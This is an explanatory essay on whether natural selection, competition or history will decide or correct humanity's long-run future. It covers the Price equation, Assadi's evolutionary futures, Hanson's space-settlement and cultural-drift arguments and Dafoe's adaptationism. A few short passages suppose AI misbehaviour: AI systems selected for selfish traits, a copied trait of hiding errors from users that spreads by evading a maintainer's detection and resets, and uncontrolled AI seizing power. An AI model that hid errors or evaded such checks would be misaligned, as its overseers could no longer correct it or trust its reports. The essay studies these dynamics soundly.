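# Will natural selection or history constrain advanced AI and correct human mistakes?

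## What the claims say, and when natural selection operates

Economists, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about how far anyone can steer the long-run future of intelligent life. Some think that plans matter little in the end, because competition between firms, states, cultures or machines will settle which ways of living persist. A hopeful version of this view adds that the same forces will clear away our errors, much as failed companies close and failed regimes fall. Others argue that advanced AI could make one set of values or institutions so durable that no rival or later generation could undo it. Central to the dispute is natural selection, which is change in a population that occurs because variants pass on their features with some fidelity and leave different numbers of copies.

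The claim that selection or history decides the outcome is easily confused with the claim that it corrects mistakes. In *The Units of Selection*, for example, Lewontin (1970) counted a tumour's growth as natural selection among the cells of a single body, because certain cells divide very fast, compete with the normal ones and finally crowd them out. Selection decides what that tissue will consist of, but it doesn't correct a mistake.

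A correction is the removal or reversal of a mistake by outside pressure, whether the mistaken party learns better or disappears and is replaced. What counts as a mistake depends on the standard used. A policy might be a mistake because the group that adopts it dies out, because it fails to get the group what it wanted, because the group would reject it after longer thought, or because it is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. Suppose a firm spends heavily on making its product safe and loses its market to a cheaper, more dangerous rival. The spending was a mistake by the standard of survival, and the market corrected it, but by most other standards the mistake was that a more dangerous product replaced a safer one.

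If survival is the standard, the claim that natural selection or history corrects mistakes is true by definition, because anything that disappears counts as a mistake. The claim then adds nothing to the observation that some things last and others don't. With any independent standard, the claim has content, but it needs evidence that things which outlast their rivals tend to do better by that standard. Evidence that competition is strong or inescapable does not show this.

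### Five long-run futures

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, opens with five things that a person might believe about the next millions of years:

- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and push it rapidly toward maximal reproductive fitness.
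- Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular "higher" goal unconnected with reproduction, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- What intelligent beings choose will stay deeply uncertain, so that at no point could anyone predict their choices over the following 1,000 years.
- People can stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, and can do so in many different shapes, so that the long run depends on what happens early.

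If history is bound to end in extinction, maximal reproduction or convergence on a higher goal, human choices could change only how and when it gets there. If the future stays unpredictable forever, people still make choices, but those choices can't reliably shape the remote future. Of these views, only the belief that early choices can become fixed gives human choices a large and lasting effect. On that view, the people who happen to choose early have this influence, and those who come later may have very little say.

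The report defends this last belief as a claim about what is feasible. It argues that an institution could preserve and pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all, or nearly all, human work at least as well and as cheaply as people. Whether anyone would build such an institution is a separate question. Forethought grants that one could reasonably argue that extinction, maximal reproduction or convergence is the probable outcome, and considers only permanent unpredictability unlikely. The five beliefs are therefore not strictly incompatible, since the future could in principle be open to early choices and still tend strongly in one direction.

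Part of the case assumes something like a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Either a democratic world government or a global tyranny would qualify. This matters for selection because a singleton has no other world order to compete with.

None of the five futures combines selection with correction. In the future of maximal reproduction, selection determines the outcome, and nobody is guaranteed to welcome it. In the future of convergence, moral errors fade, but through reflection rather than differences in copying. Someone who expects competition to correct our mistakes has to explain why selection and reflection would lead to roughly the same outcome.

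### Lewontin's three conditions

Selection can only decide things where it operates, and the usual test for that comes from Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

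He wrote that the population will change as long as all three conditions hold. The second condition concerns fitness, the expected number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves in a given environment. Fitness in this sense does not measure worth, or even health.

The conditions don't mention genes. The third requires only a correlation between parent and offspring, and Lewontin pointed out that a population would evolve whether the correlation came from Mendelian genes, other material in the cell or culture. One of his examples doesn't involve organisms. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional errors, and some of the resulting mutants were copied faster than the original. In the presence of a substance that inhibits copying, the original type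 doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the mutant gains on the original by a factor of about 35 in twenty minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's fitness advantage depended on its environment.

Natural selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that a difference in speed can be enough, using two types that each split into exactly two offspring. If one type splits every day and the other every second day, a single founder of each will have 1,024 and 32 descendants after ten days. Copying does not have to be nearly perfect either. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than individuals picked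 at random from the two generations.

This generality explains why people apply the idea of selection to subjects far from biology. In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) apply a general definition of selection to social life. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn that natural selection among AI systems may lead to selfish traits.

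Selection can also operate at several levels at once, and the levels can favour opposite outcomes. In a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell suppress the normal ones and multiply at their expense, yet a mould that carries only the abnormal kind dies. The mixture persists because selection among particles favours the abnormal ones while selection among whole organisms favours the normal ones. Predicting what competition will favour therefore requires specifying what is competing with what.

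### Chance and design

A population can also change by chance. Suppose that two kinds of program work equally well, and the server holding most copies of one kind burns down. The other kind is now in the majority, but not because of any difference between the two. When chance differences in the number of copies change the make-up of a population, the change is called random drift.

Counting copies afterwards will not separate drift from selection, since the counts could be identical. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds a causal requirement: selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait helped to cause the differences in reproduction. His requirement also deals with traits that travel as passengers. If tall plants happen to be the ones that resist a disease, height will spread along with resistance even though height does nothing for the plant. There is selection in that case, for resistance,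 but none for height. Anyone who infers from a custom's long survival that the custom is useful has to rule out both luck and a free ride. (Writers on AI also speak of "value drift", meaning unintended change over time in what a person, AI system or institution aims at. It need not involve chance or copying.)

Selection is harder to separate from deliberate design. An engineer who rewrites a program changes it directly, whether or not one version leaves more copies than another, but an engineer who makes ten versions, tests them and distributes the best one is selecting among variants, as a pigeon breeder does. Godfrey-Smith thinks the division between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology, because preference and choice play a part in many cases that biologists call natural. He also holds that variants need not arise at random. If a designer produces variants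 that are already improvements, selection can still sort them, though it explains less of the outcome. Most human institutions and most software presumably result from both design and selection, so the useful question for the larger dispute is how much of a given change each accounts for.

### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions don't help answer that question, and they are not even quite sufficient for change. The philosopher Robert Brandon devised a counterexample, which Godfrey-Smith works through with numbers. Twelve individuals differ in wealth. The richer ones have more offspring on average, and wealth runs strongly in families. But some children end up poorer than their parents, and this bias in inheritance cancels the effect of selection. The next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the last, even though all three conditions hold.

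An equation that goes back to Price (1970) keeps the two influences apart. In the form that Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives, it reads:

**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄**

- z is any measured property of a member of the population, such as its height, or a 1 if it carries some trait and a 0 if it does not. The bar marks an average, so z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one round of copying.
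- w is the number of copies that a member leaves, and w̄ is the average number.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if members with a high z tend to leave more copies, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no overall tendency.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a member's own z and the average z of its copies. E stands for the average over all members, and multiplying by w gives more weight to members that leave more copies.

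The derivation takes a few lines. Let qᵢ be the share of type i before copying. The share of the new population that descends from type i is then qᵢ′ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The old average is Σqᵢzᵢ and the new one is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′, where zᵢ′ is the average property of type i's descendants. Subtract the old from the new, add and subtract Σqᵢ′zᵢ, and the difference becomes

Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

The sum in which shares change equals Cov(w, z)/w̄, the selection term. The sum in which properties change equals E(w·Δz)/w̄, usually called the transmission term. Frank stresses that the transmission term covers every influence the selection term leaves out, such as mutation, biased copying, a new source of food or a bolt of lightning. It also covers changes an engineer makes by rewriting a program.

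Price meant his equation to apply well beyond genetics. His 1970 paper applies it to students: if the chance of passing a course varies with IQ, the covariance gives the difference in average IQ between those who enrol and those who finish, and the fuller equation covers the case in which IQs change during the course. In *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), a manuscript published after his death, he called for one mathematical theory of chemical, sociological, genetical and every other kind of selection. A drawback of this breadth is that the selection term also includes random drift, because w is the number of copies that members actually leave, luck included. Using expected numbers instead keeps drift out of that term.

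Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the equation as a tautology that can fool people into believing they have built a model. Frank, who had used the word himself years earlier, agrees that it is a tautology but doesn't see that as a defect. He regards the equation as an exact identity, another way of writing total change, that is useful because it shows which quantities matter. On either view, nobody can derive from the equation alone that competition will win out. That also requires the copying rates and the changes in transmission, and all the uncertainty is in those.

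The equation makes the two claims more precise. "Selection decides" means that the selection term outweighs the transmission term for the features and period in question. "Selection corrects" means that Cov(w, z) is positive, where z is a score on some standard of what is good. A different standard may reverse the sign. If the standard is survival itself, the claim is circular, because z is then the same as w and the covariance becomes the variance of w, which can never be negative.

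### A worked example

If half of 1,000 programs carry a trait that gives them 10% more copies, and the others leave one copy each, one round produces 550 carriers and 500 others. The carriers' share rises from 50% to 52.4%. In the equation, z is 1 for carriers and 0 for the others, w̄ is 1.05, and the covariance is 0.025. Dividing 0.025 by 1.05 gives 0.024, the same rise of 2.4 percentage points. The transmission term is zero because every copy matches its original.

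Small advantages compound over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose half a population carries a trait, and the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 10% each round. If nothing else intervenes, carriers make up 90% of the population after about 23 rounds and 99% after about 48. The arithmetic is the same whether the trait is a useful feature or a habit of hiding errors from users.

Now suppose that a maintainer checks the new copies and restores 5% of those that carry the trait to the original version. Starting again from 50%, selection adds 2.4 points and restoration takes away 2.6, and the share slips to 49.8%. It goes on falling, more and more slowly, until it settles at 45%. To see why it stops there, write s for the carriers' advantage (0.1), u for the fraction restored (0.05) and q for the carriers' share. The selection term is sq(1 − q)/w̄ and the transmission term is −u(1 + s)q/w̄.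 They cancel when

q = 1 − u(1 + s)/s,

which comes to 0.45. A trait gains less from selection as it becomes common, because there are fewer programs without it left to displace, whereas restoration goes on removing the same fraction of carriers. Other rates of restoration give other resting points:

| Carriers' copies restored each round | Share at which the trait settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
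| 1% | 89% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 8% | 12% |
| 10% | The trait disappears |

The threshold is s/(1 + s), or about 9.1%. If the maintainer restores more than that share of the copies, the number of carriers falls each round and the trait dies out, even though it still confers its 10% advantage in every round. The threshold rises with the advantage. If a trait doubled the number of copies, the maintainer would have to restore over half of them, and if it multiplied copies tenfold, over 90%.

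Biologists are familiar with this kind of balance, with mutation in the role of the maintainer. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, shows that the ratio of selection bias to transmission bias connects a range of problems, including the persistence of harmful mutations and the error threshold, which is the rate of copying errors above which selection can no longer preserve a message. Frank starts from the biologist George Williams's definition of an evolutionary unit as hereditary information on which selection acts more strongly than imperfect copying degrades it. By that definition, the trait in the example is no longer an evolutionary unit once restoration exceeds 9.1%.

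Selection can therefore operate fully without deciding the outcome, and we can calculate how much opposition this takes. The calculation assumes that the 10% advantage and the 5% restoration rate stay constant. The Price equation describes a single round, and Frank states that following a population through many rounds requires further assumptions. The constant restoration rate is the doubtful one, because restoration works only on changes that somebody detects. This limit applies to the frequent resets to a well-tested state that Forethought lists as one way to keep AI systems stable. A new variant might have the same 10% advantage but be harder to spot, so that the maintainer catches 1% of its copies instead of 5%. Each program with this variant would leave an average of 1.089 copies that keep the trait, compared with 1.045 for the older variant. The new variant would displace the old one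 and settle at 89% of the population, unless the maintainer found a better way to detect it.

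## The view that competition will decide the long-run future

The maintainer in the last example could suppress a trait because it had access to every copy. Nobody has ever had such control over all rival tribes, states or firms, and perhaps nobody ever will. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi argues that competition may therefore determine the long-run future without anyone choosing it. He doesn't think this is certain, but he thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule it out.

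### Evolutionary futures

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The result must differ greatly and lastingly from the world that the dominant actors would have made if they could have chosen its course before the competition began. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as chosen, because the parties could have bargained for it. So does a market or an election that someone set up for a purpose. The term excludes extinction, even when competition causes it. An evolutionary future is not bad by definition, and Assadi leaves open whether it would amount to value erosion, a permanent and drastic loss of the future's worth through competitive pressure.

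Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farming yields more food from a given area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, and Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because nobody chose farming for humanity. A band that foresaw all the consequences and refused to farm would still have had farmers for neighbours. Assadi claims only that this account of how farming spread is a plausible reading of the evidence. If it is right, selection determined how nearly everyone lived for millennia and left them less healthy.

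### How competition could take over

Competition might settle into a lasting equilibrium. Farming societies dominated until the industrial revolution changed what was advantageous. If technology eventually stops advancing, whichever practices are winning then may persist indefinitely, because no further revolution will change what is advantageous.

Competition might also change what actors want. A later generation could then gain the power to stop competing but still lack the choice that earlier actors had, because it would use that power to pursue aims that competition had shaped.

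Digital minds (minds that run as software) could undergo this change of aims quickly, because they might copy themselves easily and accept modifications that suit them to their work. Uncontrolled competition would spread the versions that concentrate better, care more about the job, enjoy it more or fear failure more. Traits with no use at work could disappear, as whales lost their feet. Assadi mentions an extreme case from Nick Bostrom in which consciousness disappears. Each step might look like an ordinary product improvement.

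The most explicit model concerns the settlement of space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson imagines settlers who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first keeps them. Colonies act independently, and their values differ or can mutate. Hanson asks what kind of behaviour will end up at the front of the expanding wave of settlement.

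Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and A the number it would have to launch for one to survive the journey on average. The colony then leaves G = N/A successors. Suppose that colonies at the front launch 1,000 seeds each and that one seed in 500 survives, which makes G equal to 2. A colony that stopped building earlier and launched only 600 seeds would leave 1.2 successors. That is still enough to multiply, and its seeds would arrive before everyone else's, so its descendants would become the new front. Somebody can repeat this move for as long as G is above 1. The front is stable only when settlers

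**maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1,**

where x is the distance from one generation's oasis to the next and T is the time between generations. Settlers at the front then travel at the highest average speed that still lets them replace themselves, and of all the seeds that leave an oasis, on average just one founds a new colony.

This result doesn't depend on the values of the first settlers. If some of them stop to build a lasting civilisation, they fall behind and others take the lead. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on.

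Hanson's conclusion applies most directly to the frontier, but most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind it. He assumes that stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. He says he has not properly modelled slower waves of settlers with different aims, changes in the preferences of those left behind, or coordination between colonies. Wei Dai suggested to him by email that the pressure might apply only at the borders between regions. In a 1998 reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but agreed that someone would have to work out a model.

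The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. In the paper's own model, settlers travel long distances over few generations, so selection would have fewer chances to change what they want.

Coordination could also change the result, but it would be hard to enforce at the frontier. If rules slowed the wave of settlement, some settlers might get ahead of it. In another 1998 message, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In Hanson (2008), the mix of settler "personalities" depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

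### Two AI-run states

*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article in Scientific American, gives a version of the argument set on Earth. It describes two hypothetical nation-states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. The first devotes itself to satisfying its human population, while the second spends less on its people and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology. The second state grows more powerful, may take over the first, and might eventually dispense with its own people too. The article concludes that people should try to stay economically relevant, though that would be hard to do alongside AGI.

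How fast the caring state falls behind depends on how much care slows its growth. Suppose, for illustration, that the two states start at the same size, and that the caring state grows by 6% a year and the investing state by 9%. The investing state will be twice as large after about 25 years and ten times as large after about 82. If care lowered growth by only a hundredth of a percentage point, from 9% to 8.99%, a tenfold gap would take around 25,000 years to open. Selection favours the investing state in both cases, but in the second the caring state has a very long time to find allies, agree a treaty or build defences.

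### Dafoe on military and economic rivalry

Historians have long argued over technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul treated technology almost as an independent force. Social constructivists later replied that close study of any invention shows people making decisions based on their interests and ideas, and that the bicycle, for example, could have taken a different shape.

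In 2015, Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, tried to reconcile determinism with human choice in a theory called military–economic adaptationism. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that scholars who study daily decisions tend to find choice, while scholars who study centuries tend to find patterns that no individual seems able to alter. Dafoe thinks the long-run patterns are real, and compares anyone who dismisses them to a student of wind and ripples who refuses to believe that the Moon affects the tides. Determinists lacked a mechanism for these patterns, and Dafoe proposes that rivalry produces them.

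On his account, a group can adopt any way of life at first, but it needs resources to continue, so it has to compete economically, and sooner or later it faces a neighbour with an army. He arranges these pressures in layers, with psychology and culture at the bottom and military and economic competition above them. He puts the natural environment at the top because a civilisation can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its surroundings.

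Opponents of determinism often say that technology only opens a door. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *War and Technology* (2009) says this even of weapons, though it also holds that technology shapes warfare more than any other outside force does. Dafoe agrees that technology opens the door, but adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

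His best case is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill disappeared. This lasted roughly two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Within about fifteen years, Japan had gone through a revolution and set out to learn every Western industrial art. Japan had been free to give up guns because the sea protected it, until foreign ships became powerful enough to end that protection.

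Few cases are so clear, because governments usually act before the warships arrive. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, since they want to avoid attack or coercion. Such reforms belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, because societies change without any of them losing a war, though the threat of selection may still drive the reforms.

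Anticipation also makes the theory harder to test. If a government modernises its army because its leaders admire military greatness, historians can credit either competition or ideology. Dafoe acknowledges this difficulty, and Japan is important to his argument partly because the outside pressure there was so visible.

### Why the present may mislead

Dafoe also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the United Kingdom has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would probably make them more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive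 advantage. These examples suggest that people have a good deal of freedom to choose. Assadi accepts that, but gives two reasons why it may not last.

Many people now live far above subsistence and can spend the surplus on what they value. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth in income per person must eventually stop, and population growth could then bring incomes back down to subsistence. This argument depends on the population growing enough to use up the surplus. Digital minds that can copy themselves might multiply to that point more readily than people.

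The other is that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to act on institutions. In the earlier example, a trait with a 10% advantage took about 23 rounds to spread from half the population to 90%. If institutions spread their features once every 25 years, that would take about 575 years. If technology changed which features were advantageous every 50 years, selection would have only two rounds to act, and the share would reach only 55%. If technology slowed down or features spread faster, selection would have time to finish.

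### What could prevent it

Assadi writes that a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government with a monopoly on legitimate force over all of humanity could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. Assadi finds a trend in its favour, since the highest level of organisation has risen over time, from single cells to animals to social groups, and from hunter-gatherer bands to empires and superpowers. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. National elites might hand over power voluntarily, and very different countries have similar laws on human cloning, which hints at convergence. For now, though, global bodies have little more than inducements. The International Atomic Energy Agency can offer or withhold help with civilian nuclear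 power, but it can't compel a state that defies it.

Conquest is the other way to a world government. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. But Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world, and the same gain would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Reaching 95% would require a gain of over 100-fold. Several countries might also accelerate at the same time. And a richer country can't always conquer a poorer one. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but it has nuclear weapons and artillery within range of Seoul. A world government might also be a tyranny, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life.

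Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler, through strong multilateral coordination. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. States did something similar when they agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

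Harder cases involve problems of information and commitment. The United States may not be able to prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing how to stop the retaliation. If two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could split the disputed territory 60–40 instead of fighting, but the favoured country could later use its larger share to demand more. Money held in escrow, or robots that both sides build together to enforce a treaty, might help with commitment.

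Technology can also help people cheat. A 2015 programming contest invited entrants to write arms-inspection software that looked honest but gave false results. The winning program could make an object with a very small amount of nuclear material pass as a warhead, which would let a state claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Assadi isn't convinced that AGI systems will coordinate almost perfectly, as some futurists expect, by showing each other their code and modifying themselves to keep promises. If such systems resemble scaled-up versions of current machine learning, their workings may be no more transparent to them than our brains are to us.

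The parties would agree more easily if they wanted the same things. Disputes about values may mostly be disputes about facts, or moral views may converge with reflection. Greater wealth could also make conflict less tempting, because each extra dollar matters less to people who already have a lot. But that is a feature of human psychology, and competition could favour actors who never feel they have enough.

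**Strong defensive advantage.** A group that nobody can conquer can live by its values without its rivals' agreement. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. A group with values that would put it at a disadvantage might therefore compete as hard as anyone until it is safe, and only then begin to live by those values. Its members would have to be willing to forgo consumption now for benefits far in the future, and their values would have to survive a long period of behaving like their competitors. The defence would also have to last, whereas the sea stopped protecting Japan once steamships were developed.

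### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula:

**P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of those)**

With illustrative figures, the result is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. This is a minimum because a world government could exist and still let competition continue. But the calculation excludes the chance that humanity goes extinct or that uncontrolled AI seizes power first. If that chance were 20%, the figure would fall to 12%.

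The formula uses conditional probabilities because the failures may have a common cause. If mutual distrust prevents a world government, it will probably obstruct treaties too. Someone who raised the second and third figures to 0.8 and 0.7 for this reason would get about 34%.

Assadi aims to show that one can dismiss an evolutionary future only with great confidence that at least one of the three conditions will hold. That is right, but fairly modest confidence in each condition can be enough. Someone might think a world government is 80% likely, strong coordination 80% likely without one, and strong defence 80% likely without either. The minimum probability they must then give an evolutionary future is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, which is under 1%. They could consistently think it much more likely, since the formula gives only a minimum.

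The floor depends on the premise that competition is certain to produce an evolutionary future if all three conditions are absent. Assadi makes the calculation conditional on this premise. If the chance were only 50%, the illustrative 15% would become 7.5%.

There are good reasons to put the chance below 100%. The conditions come in degrees, and weak coordination and moderately good defences may together be enough against a weak advantage. The maintainer in the earlier example could eliminate a trait without catching every altered copy. A few early accidents could also fix the outcome before selection has had many rounds to work, in which case the future would result from neither competition nor anyone's choice.

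Competition might favour something that people would have chosen anyway. Assadi observes that the world contains many good things even though evolutionary processes largely produced it. A future that people would have chosen would not be evolutionary by his definition, however fierce the competition that led to it. His premise therefore requires both that selection decides the outcome and that almost nobody would have wanted what it selects.

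The premise is more plausible over longer periods, because a single breakthrough by a rival can end a local arrangement that has resisted competition for centuries. It is most plausible where copying is fast, the advantage is large and nobody can withdraw to safety. Digital minds competing in an open market would meet these conditions more closely than nation-states with nuclear weapons do.

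## The view that nature or history corrects human mistakes

Assadi argues about which ways of life win, but leaves open whether the winners would be better than the losers. Other writers expect errors to disappear in the long run. Some think badly organised societies die and better ones replace them, some think conflict or economic development corrects errors, and others think moral reflection does.

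### Selection among cultures

Robin Hanson, whose model of space settlement appears above, thinks that selection kept human societies working for most of history but has now largely stopped doing so. He explained the argument at length in a podcast interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, and summarized it in a February 2025 post, *Our Big Oops*.

The argument starts from the idea that humans outdid other animals mainly by copying one another's behaviour. People pick up habits from many others, including people their own age, so culture can change much faster than genes. Like Lewontin, Hanson thinks natural selection can work through culture as well as genes.

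Individuals can vary some habits on their own, such as how they organise a day's work, but society enforces others, such as laws and expectations about marriage. A society can't easily test alternatives to these shared norms internally, so they improve mainly when societies with different norms fare differently. Hanson compares these norms to the features that all members of a species must share to interbreed.

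Hanson also believes that selection among groups matters more than selection within them. His evidence is that more of today's life descends from fragmented habitats, such as reefs and rainforests, than from large uniform ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones. When Ivan asked how large the effect was in biology, Hanson called it substantial but didn't have a figure available.

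Whether selection keeps shared norms useful then depends on four quantities, and Hanson thinks that all four have moved in the wrong direction over about 300 years:

| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about 1,000 people | One or two hundred national cultures, and an elite that thinks alike worldwide |
| Selection pressure | War, famine and disease finished off cultures with harmful norms | Wealth, health and peace keep nearly all cultures alive |
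| Change in conditions | The world economy doubled in about 1,000 years | It doubles in under 20 years |
| Change from within | Cultures tried to keep their old ways | Activists and youth movements try to change them |

He compares the process to driving. A driver can follow a winding road at low speed with a clear view, but will crash at high speed in fog.

The loss of variety would weaken selection even if harmful norms did as much damage as ever. If every society holds the same norm, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, however harmful the norm is. Variety also makes it more likely that some society already has a suitable norm when conditions change. Suppose each culture has a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding a norm that suits the new conditions. Among 100,000 independent villages, about 100 would have one, while the chance that even one of 150 nations would is about 14%.

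Counting cultures is difficult, and Hanson has no index. He leaves out differences in food, festivals or favourite films because they barely affect who survives and has children. He told Ivan that there might be ten distinct cultures today by a generous count, which would still be a fall of several orders of magnitude.

As for change from within, Hanson thinks that elites began to favour deliberate cultural change around 1900, about when high schools brought young people together and gave them a culture of their own. This would have been harmless if the movements that followed had aimed at whatever helps a society last, but he thinks they responded to other cues, so their direction was more or less random with respect to survival. He calls change in a society's norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive "cultural drift". It differs from random drift in population biology because the people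 who change the norms usually have reasons for doing so.

### From falling births to replacement

Hanson came to this theory through falling birth rates. He traces them to shared norms, such as parenting that demands a lot of attention and having children later. If they continue, he expects the population to shrink, then the economy, and then the rate of innovation. Fertile, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) would keep growing, and in a few centuries their values would prevail.

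The link between population and innovation comes from growth models by economists such as Charles Jones. In a simple version, new ideas arrive in proportion to the number of people. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, all future ideas add up to what today's population would produce in 100 years. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan's essay after the interview, points out that Jones described his results as a possibility, not a forecast. It also quotes Robert Boyd, a leading scholar of cultural evolution, who thinks that research institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry more about a population of 100,000 than one of billions. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

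Hanson says the Amish number about 400,000 and have doubled every 20 years for over a century. Population data support the recent growth rate. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which tracks Amish settlements, estimated about 178,000 Amish in North America in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024, which implies a doubling every 20.5 years. The Israel Democracy Institute's figures for the Haredim in Israel, about 750,000 in 2009 and 1.34 million in 2023, imply a doubling about every 17 years.

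Eight billion is 20,000 times 400,000, so the number of doublings that would take the Amish to the present world population is

**log₂(20,000) ≈ 14.3.**

At 20 years per doubling, that takes about 286 years. The Amish could become a majority sooner if the rest of the world's population shrank. If it fell by half a percent a year, the two populations would be equal, at about 2.3 billion each, after about 250 years.

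This calculation assumes that the group keeps growing at the same rate until it is 20,000 times larger. *Cultural Evolution 2*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes such cases as a race between a minority's births and the majority's power to assimilate it. Suppose a group would grow 2.35-fold every twenty years if nobody left. If 15% of each generation leave, it doubles every twenty years. If half leave, it needs over 1,200 years to grow 20,000-fold, and if 60% leave, it shrinks.

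Ivan suggested that modern society might sustain itself indefinitely by assimilating the children of fertile religious families, who keep moving to the cities. Hanson thinks this can work only while the dominant culture is large and attractive. As it shrinks, it has less to offer people who leave the Amish, and those who leave won't necessarily rebuild a high-technology civilisation.

His precedent is early Christianity, which he says doubled its numbers in the Roman Empire every 20 years for three centuries. Fifteen doublings would turn 1,000 people into 33 million, close to the growth that the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). But the early Christians gained many members by conversion, whereas the Amish grow almost entirely through births. *Cultural Evolution 2* reports that readers had trouble finding cases in which a minority replaced a majority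 by births alone. Cases such as the Anglo-Saxons replacing the Celts in England tended to involve invasions. The Amish projection therefore follows from the present growth rate, but there is little historical evidence that such a rate can last long enough.

### Whose problem is it?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post about a talk Hanson gave in 2024, objects that if the Amish replace a culture that couldn't sustain itself, selection has apparently done its job. Hanson asks his audience to look at culture from the outside, as a process that serves humanity. From that point of view, maladapted cultures should die and better adapted ones should spread if selection is healthy. Yet the losses that worry him, such as liberal norms and several centuries of innovation, are losses from the point of view of people inside the culture. The post asks why he needs the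 theory at all, when he could just say that liberal societies are shrinking and that this is bad.

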